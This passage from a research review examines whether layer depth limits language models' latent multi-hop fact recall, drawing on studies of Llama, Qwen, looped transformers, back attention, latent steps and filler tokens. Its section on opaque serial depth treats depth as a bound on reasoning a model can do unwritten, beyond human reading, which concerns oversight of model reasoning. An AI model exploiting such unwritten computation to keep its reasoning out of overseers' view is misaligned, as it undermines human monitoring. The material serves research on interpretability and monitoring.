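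The first-hop test changed a prompt about "the singer of 'Thriller'" to one about "the singer of 'Superstition'" and used the logit lens to check whether the hidden state at the end of the phrase pointed more strongly to Stevie Wonder. A second version changed the relation instead of the song. The second-hop test shifted the hidden state in the direction that most increased Stevie Wonder's score and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". A model would pass each test half the time by chance.

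| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, changing the song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, changing the relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Evidence of the first hop became stronger with model size, but evidence of the second did not. Yang and colleagues thought this might explain an earlier finding by Press and others that the compositionality gap did not shrink in larger models. They suggested the cause could be a basic limitation of the architecture or pretraining.

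If too few layers had been limiting the second hop, the 70B model, which has 80 layers, should have done better than the 7B model, which has 32. However, the second-hop test measures only whether the predictions move in the right direction, so a model with a much more effective second hop could get the same score. The percentages also come from the best layer in each model, which slightly favours models with more layers.

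Later models have made the more pessimistic reading of these results outdated. Accuracy on two- and three-hop questions has risen a great deal since November 2024, when *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* raised the possibility that scaling and current training methods would not be enough and that developers might have to change the architecture. But developers changed so much between models that the rise can't be credited to size.

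### Llama 3 8B and 70B

Biran and colleagues measured the layer at which each hop becomes readable in three pairs of models, with both models in a pair drawn from the same family. The table gives the mean layers for correct two-hop answers and, in brackets, each layer's position as a share of the model's total depth.

| Model | Layers in model | Bridge readable | Answer readable | Layers left after answer |
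|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 (28%) | 16.2 (51%) | 15.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 (19%) | 16.9 (42%) | 23.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 (28%) | 13.5 (42%) | 18.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 (34%) | 30.7 (38%) | 49.3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 (17%) | 14.1 (44%) | 17.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 (14%) | 13.5 (38%) | 22.5 |

Llama 3 70B takes about three times as many layers as Llama 3 8B to reach the bridge entity, so the larger model did not finish the first hop earlier relative to its depth. The true difference may be greater, because Patchscopes makes 240 attempts per layer to identify the bridge in an 80-layer model and 96 in a 32-layer one.

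In the other two pairs, Llama 2 and Pythia, the larger model by contrast reaches the bridge slightly earlier, both in layer number and as a fraction of total depth. But the models within these pairs differ much less in depth, so they are weaker evidence of what a model does with many extra layers.

The 70B model has about 53 layers left when the bridge becomes readable, compared with 23 in the 8B model. The gap between the mean layers for the bridge and the answer is also slightly smaller in the 70B model, at 3.6 layers instead of 4.6. If each further hop took as many layers as the second, the 8B model would have enough layers for six hops and the 70B model for 15. If the layer-budget explanation is right, the larger model should follow chains more than twice as long.

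That estimate depends heavily on how many layers each further hop takes. If every hop took as many layers as the first, the 8B model would have enough layers for three hops and the 70B model for only two. The gap between bridge and answer is also uncertain, because Patchscopes decoded the bridge in 63 per cent of the 70B model's correct answers and the final answer in 86 per cent, so the two means cover different sets of questions. Timings from two-hop queries aren't enough to determine which estimate is closer.

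The difference between the two estimates matters for any deeper model. The limit of L/d hops rises with the number of layers, L, only if the layers per hop, d, do not rise in step. If a deeper model spreads each hop over proportionally more layers, so that d = fL for some fixed share f, then

L/d = L/(fL) = 1/f

and the limit doesn't change however many layers the model has.

### Whether extra layers do new work

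Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested for this kind of stretching in two of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers and the other with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers. For every pair of layers, the researchers trained a linear map to predict the larger model's hidden state from the smaller model's.

Layers at the same relative height in the 1.5B and 14B models matched best, so a layer halfway up one corresponded to a layer halfway up the other. If the 14B model first did everything the 1.5B model does and then built on the results, its later layers should have been hard to predict. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model probably spreads the same kind of computation over more layers, in smaller steps. But the maps measure overall similarity, so they could miss an extra lookup that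 changes only a small part of the hidden state.

The same researchers also ran maths problems through Llama 3.1 70B, first normally and then with one layer skipped, and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. These changes were large when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model and small when it was in the second half, though skipping a second-half layer still changed the next-token prediction. The researchers conclude that the second half mostly refines that prediction and builds few new results on earlier ones. If this also holds for recall, an 80-layer model has only about 40 layers in which to chain facts.

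Csordás and colleagues cite Gromov and others, who removed half of a model's layers with little loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but a larger loss on mathematics. If a model can answer factual questions without those layers, it probably looks up most facts in the remaining ones, as the fact-location explanation assumes.

To find out whether longer chains use later layers, Csordás and colleagues calculated a "depth score" for questions from MQuAKE:

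depth score = Σ (l × eₗ) / Σ eₗ

Here eₗ is the effect of skipping layer l, so the score is the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect. If extra hops use later layers, the score should rise with the number of hops. It did not, which seems to contradict premise 1 of the layer-budget argument, that models resolve hops one after another.

But this test could easily miss chaining. It used only 20 random questions for each number of hops, and the score is an average over the whole stack, so using a few extra layers would barely change it. The score also counts only effects on later tokens. A model that reaches "Yoko Ono" at the last token of the prompt uses the result to predict the very next token. Skipping one of the late layers involved would change that prediction but hardly affect the score. And if the model failed on the longer questions or took shortcuts, there would be no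 extra hops to detect.

### The same pattern in four sizes of Qwen

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, 2025) extended this work to four sizes of Qwen 2.5. They measured each model's effective depth, which they define as the layers up to the point where layer contributions switch from mostly removing information from the hidden state to mostly reinforcing what it already contains. The table gives their results for the instruction-tuned models on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding.

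| Model | Layers in model | Effective depth | Share of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 17 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 18 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 28 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 44 | 69% |

The 1.5B and 7B models in the first two rows both have 28 layers, and the switch happens at almost the same point in both, even though the 7B model has more than four times as many parameters. In these models, the position of the switch depends much more on the number of layers than on the number of parameters.

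The number of unused layers is less clear. When Hu and colleagues used the logit lens to find where predictions begin to settle, their estimate of the same four models' effective depth rose to between 79 and 97 per cent of the layers. They acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. On every measure, though, the largest model has many more effective layers than the smallest, so it would still have room for longer chains if each hop did not also use more layers.

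The share of layers in use also stayed about the same on harder problems, from HellaSwag to competition mathematics, and in models trained to write long chains of reasoning. Improvements in written reasoning do not seem to come from using more layers per token. None of these tasks measured recall over several hops.

Training may explain why large models make so little use of their later layers. Csordás and colleagues trained transformers with 244 million parameters from scratch on maths problems, and these models did use later layers for later steps. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on the task mostly failed to produce the same pattern. An ordinary transformer can therefore put successive steps in successive layers, as the Saarland network did, but pretraining may do little to encourage this. These results fit the training explanation better than a shortage of layers.

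### Depth with the number of parameters fixed

Deeper models generally perform better. Csordás and colleagues found this across 132 open base models, even after accounting for other measures of scale. But this correlation is weak evidence that depth itself improves performance, since developers who build deeper models may also train them differently.

Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled version of the comparison in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*. They built models of many depths in three sizes, with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. Within each size, they narrowed the feed-forward sublayers to offset the parameters added by extra layers, and left the width of the hidden state and the attention sublayers unchanged.

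A transformer layer of width d usually has 12d² parameters, with 4d² in attention and 8d² in the feed-forward sublayer. If the number of layers doubles while the width and total parameter count stay fixed, each layer has 6d² parameters. Attention still takes 4d², so the feed-forward sublayer shrinks to 2d² and the model's total feed-forward capacity halves.

Petty and colleagues pretrained each model on about 131 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it on four tasks that required new combinations of familiar words and grammar. In one task, a model might have to interpret "hedgehog" as the object of a sentence after seeing it only as a subject in training.

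Deeper models generally did better, even among models that were equally good at predicting text. But most of the gain came from the first few layers. On one task, accuracy levelled off at four to six layers, and on two others at two to four, with little difference between the three model sizes. Csordás and colleagues overstate the result when they cite the work as finding that depth does not help with this kind of generalisation, because it did help up to a point.

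Even the deepest of the largest models consistently failed on sentences with new structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than any in training, so adding layers did not teach the models to extend a pattern beyond the lengths they had seen. This failure is the most relevant to multi-hop recall because such sentences are a little like "the country of birth of the spouse of the performer of Imagine", which nests one description inside another.

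The tasks did not require the models to recall stored facts. Results from the same design would be harder to interpret on tasks that did. Feed-forward sublayers are a main store of facts, so a model with twice the layers and half the feed-forward capacity might store fewer facts but have more layers in which to retrieve them.

### How deep deployed models are

Counting layers is difficult when models use different designs. For example, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) ask in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* whether a normalising operation should count as its own layer. Instead of counting layers, they break a model's computation into simple operations on at most two numbers and find the longest sequence in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers counts as three steps, because a network can add them in pairs,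 then add the four results in pairs, then add the last two.

Opaque serial depth is the longest such sequence that does not pass through something a person can read, such as a written token. For a model that answers immediately, it equals serial depth. Researchers track it because it gives an upper limit on how long a model's reasoning can be without being written down, where nobody can read it.

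Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 8,192 tokens, a 32-layer model with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has a depth of about 2,500. An 80-layer model twice as wide has 2.5 times as many layers and a depth of about 6,560, which is 2.6 times as much. Depth is proportional to the number of layers, and doubling the width adds only four steps to each layer.

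Depth therefore grows much more slowly than the number of parameters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B. The larger model's bound is 2.6 times as high, with about 27 times the parameters. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound of 13,750 for the next-generation Gemma 4 31B, only 18 per cent more than for Gemma 3 27B.

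Small differences between these figures mean little because Engels and colleagues used software and longer texts, while the Gemma 3 figures are hand calculations. The counting rules matter even more. Sheffield and colleagues allow more complex operations and get 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half the earlier figure. Upper bounds can also be loose. The bound for Gemma 4 26B A4B, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, is 21,235, much higher than the bound for the larger 31B model.

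Across open-weight models, Sheffield and colleagues found that serial depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. The two exceptions are Kimi-K3, which is deeper for its number of layers because its attention works partly in sequence, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They regard DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure as a flaw in the measure, because it comes from long but very small normalising calculations that could not carry out useful reasoning.

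They also found that depth grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token. Ten times as many parameters would then mean less than twice the depth. If training compute continues to grow fivefold each year and developers divide it between data and parameters in the usual way, depth would grow by a factor of

5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22

per year, doubling every three to four years.

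Companies do not usually publish the layer counts of their leading models, so the trend in those models' depth is less certain. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who recently responded to concerns about GPT-6 Astra's architecture by saying that the depth of the company's present frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Outsiders can't check this, but it agrees with the slow growth in the depth of open models.

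### Better recall at a similar depth

If models now follow longer chains with about as many layers as before, the number of layers can't have been what stopped earlier models. To support this argument, researchers would need to give the same questions to older and newer models of known depth, check each fact separately, and rule out shortcuts and hidden reasoning. Each available comparison meets some of these conditions.

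Among open models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B come closest to a pair that differs only in depth. GPT-J has 28 layers and Llama 3 has 32, and their hidden states are the same size. On MQuAKE, Llama 3's composition rate at four hops was about twice GPT-J's. The four extra layers are unlikely to explain that difference, though shortcuts might explain it.

Models are less likely to use shortcuts on Greenblatt's unusual questions, and Gemini 3 Pro did far better than GPT-4 on the two-hop questions. But Google has not published Gemini's depth, and GPT-4 may not have known all the facts.

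Pachocki's statement allows only a rough comparison of GPT-4 with Astra, because a factor of two in depth could raise a limit of two hops to four, as the layer-budget explanation predicts.

The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra has the same problem. Subramani put Sol's limit at two to three hops and Astra's at four to five. Sheffield and colleagues note reports that Astra may be a looped transformer, and think OpenAI's previous models could have been slightly shallower than GPT-4. Astra might therefore have two or three times the depth of its predecessors, and that extra depth could explain the whole gain.

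Filler tokens provide better evidence because they allow a comparison within a single model. In Greenblatt's tests, they nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at three hops and Claude Opus 4's at two, although the models still had to produce each answer in one pass through the same layers. If the models did not reason in hidden text, every chain they completed with filler tokens fits within their depth, so many of their failures without filler tokens can't have been due to too few layers.

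None of this would rule out a limit on recall from the number of layers. If newer models had learned to resolve each hop in fewer layers, the limit would still exist, but at a higher number of hops.

The Qwen 2.5 models would allow a more direct test, since their weights are public and their layer counts do not rise in proportion to their parameter counts. Researchers could give all four sizes the same shortcut-free questions with two, three and four hops and compare their composition rates. If each hop takes a fixed number of layers, the 1.5B and 7B models should reach their limit at the same chain length, because both have 28 layers, and the 32B model's limit should be more than twice as long. A clear improvement from 1.5B to 7B could not come from extra layers.

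## Giving the model more sequential steps without written reasoning

Adding ordinary layers to a model also adds weights, but a looped transformer gains depth without them. It sends the hidden states through a block of layers, then feeds the results back into the bottom of the same block:

H(r+1) = f(H(r))

Here H(r) is the set of hidden states for all tokens after r passes, and f is the block. A block of L layers that runs R times has a serial depth of L × R, the same as an ordinary model with L × R layers. Comparing these two models tests the fact-location explanation, since only the looped model can access every stored fact on every pass.

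Back attention also lets a lower layer read what higher layers produced on a previous pass. Latent-step models return late results to early layers by feeding their final hidden state back in as if it were the next word. Filler tokens, such as the numbers in Greenblatt's tests, add computation but don't send later layers' results back to earlier ones.

| Change | Adds serial depth | Late results can reach facts in early layers |
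|---|---|---|
| New layers on top | Yes | No |
| Looping | Yes | Yes, on every pass after the first |
| Back attention | Yes | Yes, from the layer that has it upwards |
| Latent steps | Yes | Yes, at every step |
| Filler tokens | No | No |

### Equal depth, with and without shared layers

Kohli and colleagues made this comparison in April 2026, using the same kind of data as Wang and colleagues. They trained a four-layer block that ran one, two, four or eight times, and an ordinary eight-layer model. Their hardest test questions required combining two facts, neither of which had been combined with another fact in training.

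The four-layer block learned to answer some of these questions when it ran twice, but not when it ran only once. The eight-layer model had the same serial depth as the looped block and twice as many layers of weights, yet it stayed at zero however long it trained. Since neither depth nor size explains the difference, the remaining explanation is the reuse of layers. Running the block four times reduced the training needed from 7,000 rounds to about 2,000.

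The fact-location explanation predicts this result, though Kohli and colleagues' readings of the hidden states complicate that explanation a little. In the eight-layer model, the bridge entity became readable at about layer 5 when the facts had appeared in two-hop questions, but only at layer 7 or later, with at most one layer left, when they had not. This delay probably isn't the main cause of failure, though, because Zhang and colleagues' eight-layer model usually succeeded when only the first fact was never-composed.

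### Longer chains from more loops

In a second experiment, Kohli and colleagues tested whether extra loops allow longer chains. They used 200 entities and 10 relations, started training with two-hop questions, and added the next length only after a model scored 95 per cent on new questions of the current length. The point where a model stopped advancing shows the longest chain it could learn.

The ordinary four-layer model learned two or three hops. A block that ran six times learned 13, and one that ran eight times learned 16. That is about two layers per hop, so depth limits these models even when every pass can access every fact. But the number of hops wasn't strictly proportional to depth. A block that ran seven times also learned 16, and a model trained with a random number of loops, from two to eight, learned chains of more than 20.

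Ordinary models with 8, 16 and 24 layers also learned longer chains than the four-layer model, but shorter chains than looped models of the same depth. This again fits the explanation based on where facts are stored, since only the ordinary models need copies of facts at several depths.

A looped model can also run for more loops than it did in training. Without extra loops, all the models struggled on chains longer than those they had trained on. Extra loops raised the six-loop model's limit from 13 hops to 17 and the eight-loop model's from 16 to 24. When the researchers trained both on chains of up to 12 hops, the six-loop model reached 14 and the eight-loop model 19. Models trained with four or fewer loops did not benefit. In a related comparison, Kohli and colleagues count a length as reached at 60 per cent accuracy, so a model's answers may be unreliable on the longest chains.

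Too many loops make the answers worse, a problem known as overthinking. Kohli and colleagues tracked how far the right entity's score was ahead of its closest rival's. The lead grew with each loop up to a peak and then shrank, even on short chains. The peak was lower on long chains, so a smaller drop could erase the lead. The model with a random number of loops held its lead for longer, but going beyond 15 loops didn't improve its results on new chain lengths. The researchers got better results by stopping when two loops in a row gave nearly the same prediction and the model was confident in it. Without the confidence condition, the model often stopped too soon.

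An earlier version of the experiment produced much better results. Models trained on chains of up to 40 hops did well at 80, but activation patching on a 60-hop question showed that the answer depended mostly on the last few relations. When relations map many entities to the same one, the last few can nearly determine the answer. For example, "the currency of the country of birth of" leaves few likely answers, whoever the question is about. Kohli and colleagues then rebuilt the dataset so that no relation maps two entities to the same one, and the lengths given above come from that version.

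### Why very long chains still fail

Liang, Jin and Pan (*Beyond the Training Horizon*, September 2026) examined the internal workings of small looped models of this type. They trained a three-layer block on questions of up to 11 hops, again with relations that lead every entity to a different one. Each bridge entity formed at the token for the relation that leads to it, and the chain advanced by one or two tokens per loop, so these models resolve hops in order and use one and a half to three layers per hop. When they swapped the entity at hop 12, beyond the training range, the next entity changed to match in 56 per cent of cases.

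The chain becomes less reliable as it gets longer. On 29-hop questions, the average peak probability of the correct entity fell from 98 per cent at hop 5 to 71 per cent at hop 16. Liang and colleagues also studied a design that keeps the current entity at the answer token and adds the original input back in before each loop. They copied the state at that token from a 20-token question into a 30-token question that began the same way. Accuracy on hops 12 to 19 rose from 5.5 to 83.6 per cent. The longer question's relation tokens were unchanged, so most of the damage was in the state carrying the current entity.

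Neither design reliably recovered from its errors. If mistakes are never corrected, an error rate of 3 per cent per hop leaves only 40 per cent of 30-hop chains correct. Liang and colleagues add that the error rate can rise as chains get longer, which makes accuracy fall faster. Looping can move the depth limit, but it doesn't stop errors from compounding over hops.

### A bridge that is readable but hard to use

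A looped model can fail even a two-hop question after finding the bridge entity, when it could still look up the next fact. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used two separate sets of 500 invented entities. The training data contained every individual fact about both sets, but two-hop questions about only the first. A model that ran its block twice correctly answered 71.1 per cent of new questions about the first set and 8.3 per cent about the second.

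The model could recall every individual fact in one pass. On two-hop questions in both sets, the logit lens gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 100 per cent after the first pass. The block that stored the second fact then ran again, so neither identifying the bridge entity too late nor the location of the second fact can explain the failures.

Fu and colleagues traced them to the form of the bridge's hidden state. The block receives token embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input, on the first pass and the output of that pass on the second. They compared the bridge's hidden state with its embedding using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was only 0.33 for the first set and 0.27 for the second.

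To test whether this mismatch caused the failures, they changed the hidden state at the bridge's position between the two passes, without retraining the model. The new state was

(1 − α) × hidden state + α × embedding of the most probable token

with the embedding rescaled first. At α = 0.1, accuracy on the second set rose from 8.3 to 25.9 per cent. At about 0.5, accuracy on both sets approached 100 per cent.

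This is strong evidence that representation was the obstacle, since the weights and the number of passes stayed the same. The method is also close to written reasoning, because the model's prediction of the bridge entity is fed back into the block much as a written word would be, at a position the researchers chose.

Kohli and colleagues' looped model did better without this help, probably because of its training data. The entities in that data had about 20 facts each, and only one in 20 facts was never composed, so nearly every entity had served as a bridge in other questions, whereas none of the entities in Fu and colleagues' second set had. Fu and colleagues also trained on only two two-hop questions per composed fact, compared with about seven in Kohli and colleagues' data. Looping makes the facts available, but the model may still need training on questions that use an entity as a bridge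 before it can use that entity's hidden state to look them up.

Liang and colleagues found a related problem in longer chains. As in ordinary models, a bridge entity could be readable without being usable. When the bridge had just formed, the correct next entity scored 0.65. After further loops, that score fell to 0.04, even though the logit lens could still identify the bridge 97 per cent of the time. Adding one fixed vector to the hidden state raised the score to 0.70.

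Fu and colleagues built their correction into a new design, also called DiscoLoop. After each pass except the last, it adds to each hidden state an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token. This raised two-hop accuracy to nearly 100 per cent on both sets. With three passes and some three-hop training questions, it scored about 90 per cent on two hops and 65 per cent on three in the second set, compared with about 5 per cent and almost zero for the plain looped model. If the third hop reduced accuracy by the same proportion as the second, the three-hop score would be 81 per cent, so the third hop still reduces accuracy more than the second.

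### Looped models trained on ordinary text

Fu and colleagues got similar results when they put their invented facts into English sentences such as "Finley's teacher's wife is Charlie". They also pretrained three looped models with 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of educational and mathematical text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 per cent on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for the plain looped design. The difference is small and comes from single training runs, and none of the benchmarks isolates multi-hop recall.

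Larger looped models include Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, and Ouro. Kohli and colleagues report that such models often beat ordinary models with more parameters on popular benchmarks. They also cite conflicting studies of Huginn's hidden states. Lu and others found little evidence of reasoning in them, while Du and others could distinguish the states that led to right answers from those that led to wrong ones. Neither finding shows that Huginn chains more stored facts than an ordinary model would.

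Looping may also reduce the number of facts a model stores. According to Kohli and colleagues, Saunshi and others pretrained looped models on 250 billion tokens and found them better at reasoning than their size would suggest, but worse at memorising and at predicting text than ordinary models of the same depth. This is unsurprising, because a model that runs one block four times has only a quarter as many distinct layers in which to store facts. A looped model could therefore have a higher composition rate than an ordinary model of equal depth and still answer fewer multi-hop questions, because it stores fewer of the individual facts they require.

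These results don't show whether looping lengthens recall chains in large models trained on ordinary text. The gains in hop count come from small networks in which most entities and relations have their own token, and Kohli and colleagues warn against assuming that the gains carry over.

### Letting lower layers read higher ones

One advantage of back attention is that researchers can add it to an already trained model and test it on real facts. Yu and colleagues designed it to correct the errors they had traced in questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The model first runs normally. A chosen lower layer then attends to the states that higher layers produced at every token and adds the result to its own input, and the model runs again from that layer. Back attention resembles back-patching, except that training determines which states to bring back.

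The researchers added a back-attention module to layer 6 of four pretrained models and trained only the new weights. On Biran and colleagues' two-hop questions, accuracy rose from 11.5 to 47.8 per cent in Llama 3 8B, and from 6–9 per cent to 37–43 per cent in the other three models. In the Mozart example, layer 6 at the last token learned to attend mainly to layers 27 to 30 at "mother", where information about Maria, the bridge entity, had formed.

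Some of that gain surely comes from the training itself. The February 2025 version of the paper compares each model only with the same model before training, not with a copy that received the same training without back attention. Llama 3's score on a set of arithmetic word problems also rose from 21 to 89 per cent, so the training probably taught the models much about the tasks and the expected answer format.

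A test on an older Llama model is more informative because every version received training. On sums of three numbers, accuracy was 67 per cent before training and 93 per cent with back attention at layer 6, then declined steadily as the researchers moved back attention to higher layers. Returning information to a low layer seems to help. But moving back attention higher also leaves fewer layers to run again, so it's unclear whether the benefit comes from extra depth or from renewed access to what the lower layers store.

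### Latent steps

In latent-step models, each extra step passes a hidden state through the whole network again, so the model has more serial depth and access to all its stored facts. The hidden states don't have to correspond to any word. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studied one such method, CODI, which trains a model to reason without writing out its steps by imitating a version of itself that does write them out.

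Their main model had three layers and took six latent steps before answering. Its task was a chain of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the current number by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. With a starting number of 7 and inputs 3 and 4, the model should get 22 and then 39. Every step uses the same rule, so the model doesn't have to look up stored facts.

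On two-step problems, the bridge number was readable throughout the latent steps, and changing the early latent steps changed the answer. On three-step problems, both bridge numbers were readable. On problems with four or more steps, only the last one or two bridge numbers were readable, even in chains of 31 steps. Allowing up to 20 latent steps did not reliably produce a fuller chain.

Six latent steps give a three-layer model roughly 20 layers in sequence, far more than the number of arithmetic steps, so a shortage of layers can't explain the change at four steps. Liang and Pan's explanation is that the model doesn't need to keep all the information from earlier steps. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50, for example, leaves only five possible remainders, so most of the earlier information no longer affects the answer. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50, and multiplying by any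 of them loses information in this way. A model can therefore do well by tracking only the end of the chain.

When a prime number such as 41 replaces 50, no step loses information, so the model must follow the whole chain. Accuracy fell sharply with this change, and on long chains even the last bridge number was no longer readable. The model had the extra depth, but training had not taught it to use that depth for a long chain. This fits the training explanation better than the layer-budget one, although evidence from arithmetic in such small models may not apply to recall.

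### Why filler tokens add no depth

Filler tokens, like any longer prompt, let the model do more computation in parallel but add no serial depth. The next filler token is the same whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom the way a written "John Lennon" can.

Filler tokens can help with tasks that split into separate checks. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer on 3SUM, the task of deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The model can check different combinations at different tokens, and filler helped more as the lists grew longer, up to 12 items. Commercial models of the time, including Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks.

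Some newer models do benefit from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The table gives their accuracy without filler and with the most helpful amount reported.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a recalled one | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add two recalled numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
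| Give a letter of a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations in the prompt | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The gain on the equations seems surprising because each value depends on the one before, so parallel work shouldn't shorten the chain. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to compare DeepSeek V3's hidden states with and without filler. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared one after another in successively higher layers at the answer token. With 25 dots, the values still appeared in successively higher layers, but at different dots. The model had enough layers for the chain even without filler, and filler seems to have made each step more reliable.

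The models also use what they compute at these tokens. When the researchers replaced the stored attention data for 100 dots with data from a different question about adding to a recalled number, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the possible next tokens. The model gave that answer 13 per cent of the time. As expected, filler placed before the question did not help, because those tokens can't attend to the text that follows.

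The benefit is not general. Qwen 3 480B gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that adding 10 to 1,000 filler tokens had no overall effect on frontier models' immediate answers across a range of benchmarks. Repeating the question produced moderate gains for GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus models. A second copy adds no serial depth either, but it removes a disadvantage of English word order. When "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" is repeated, the second "spouse" comes after the first "Imagine", so when the model processes that "spouse", it can use what it has already worked out at "Imagine".
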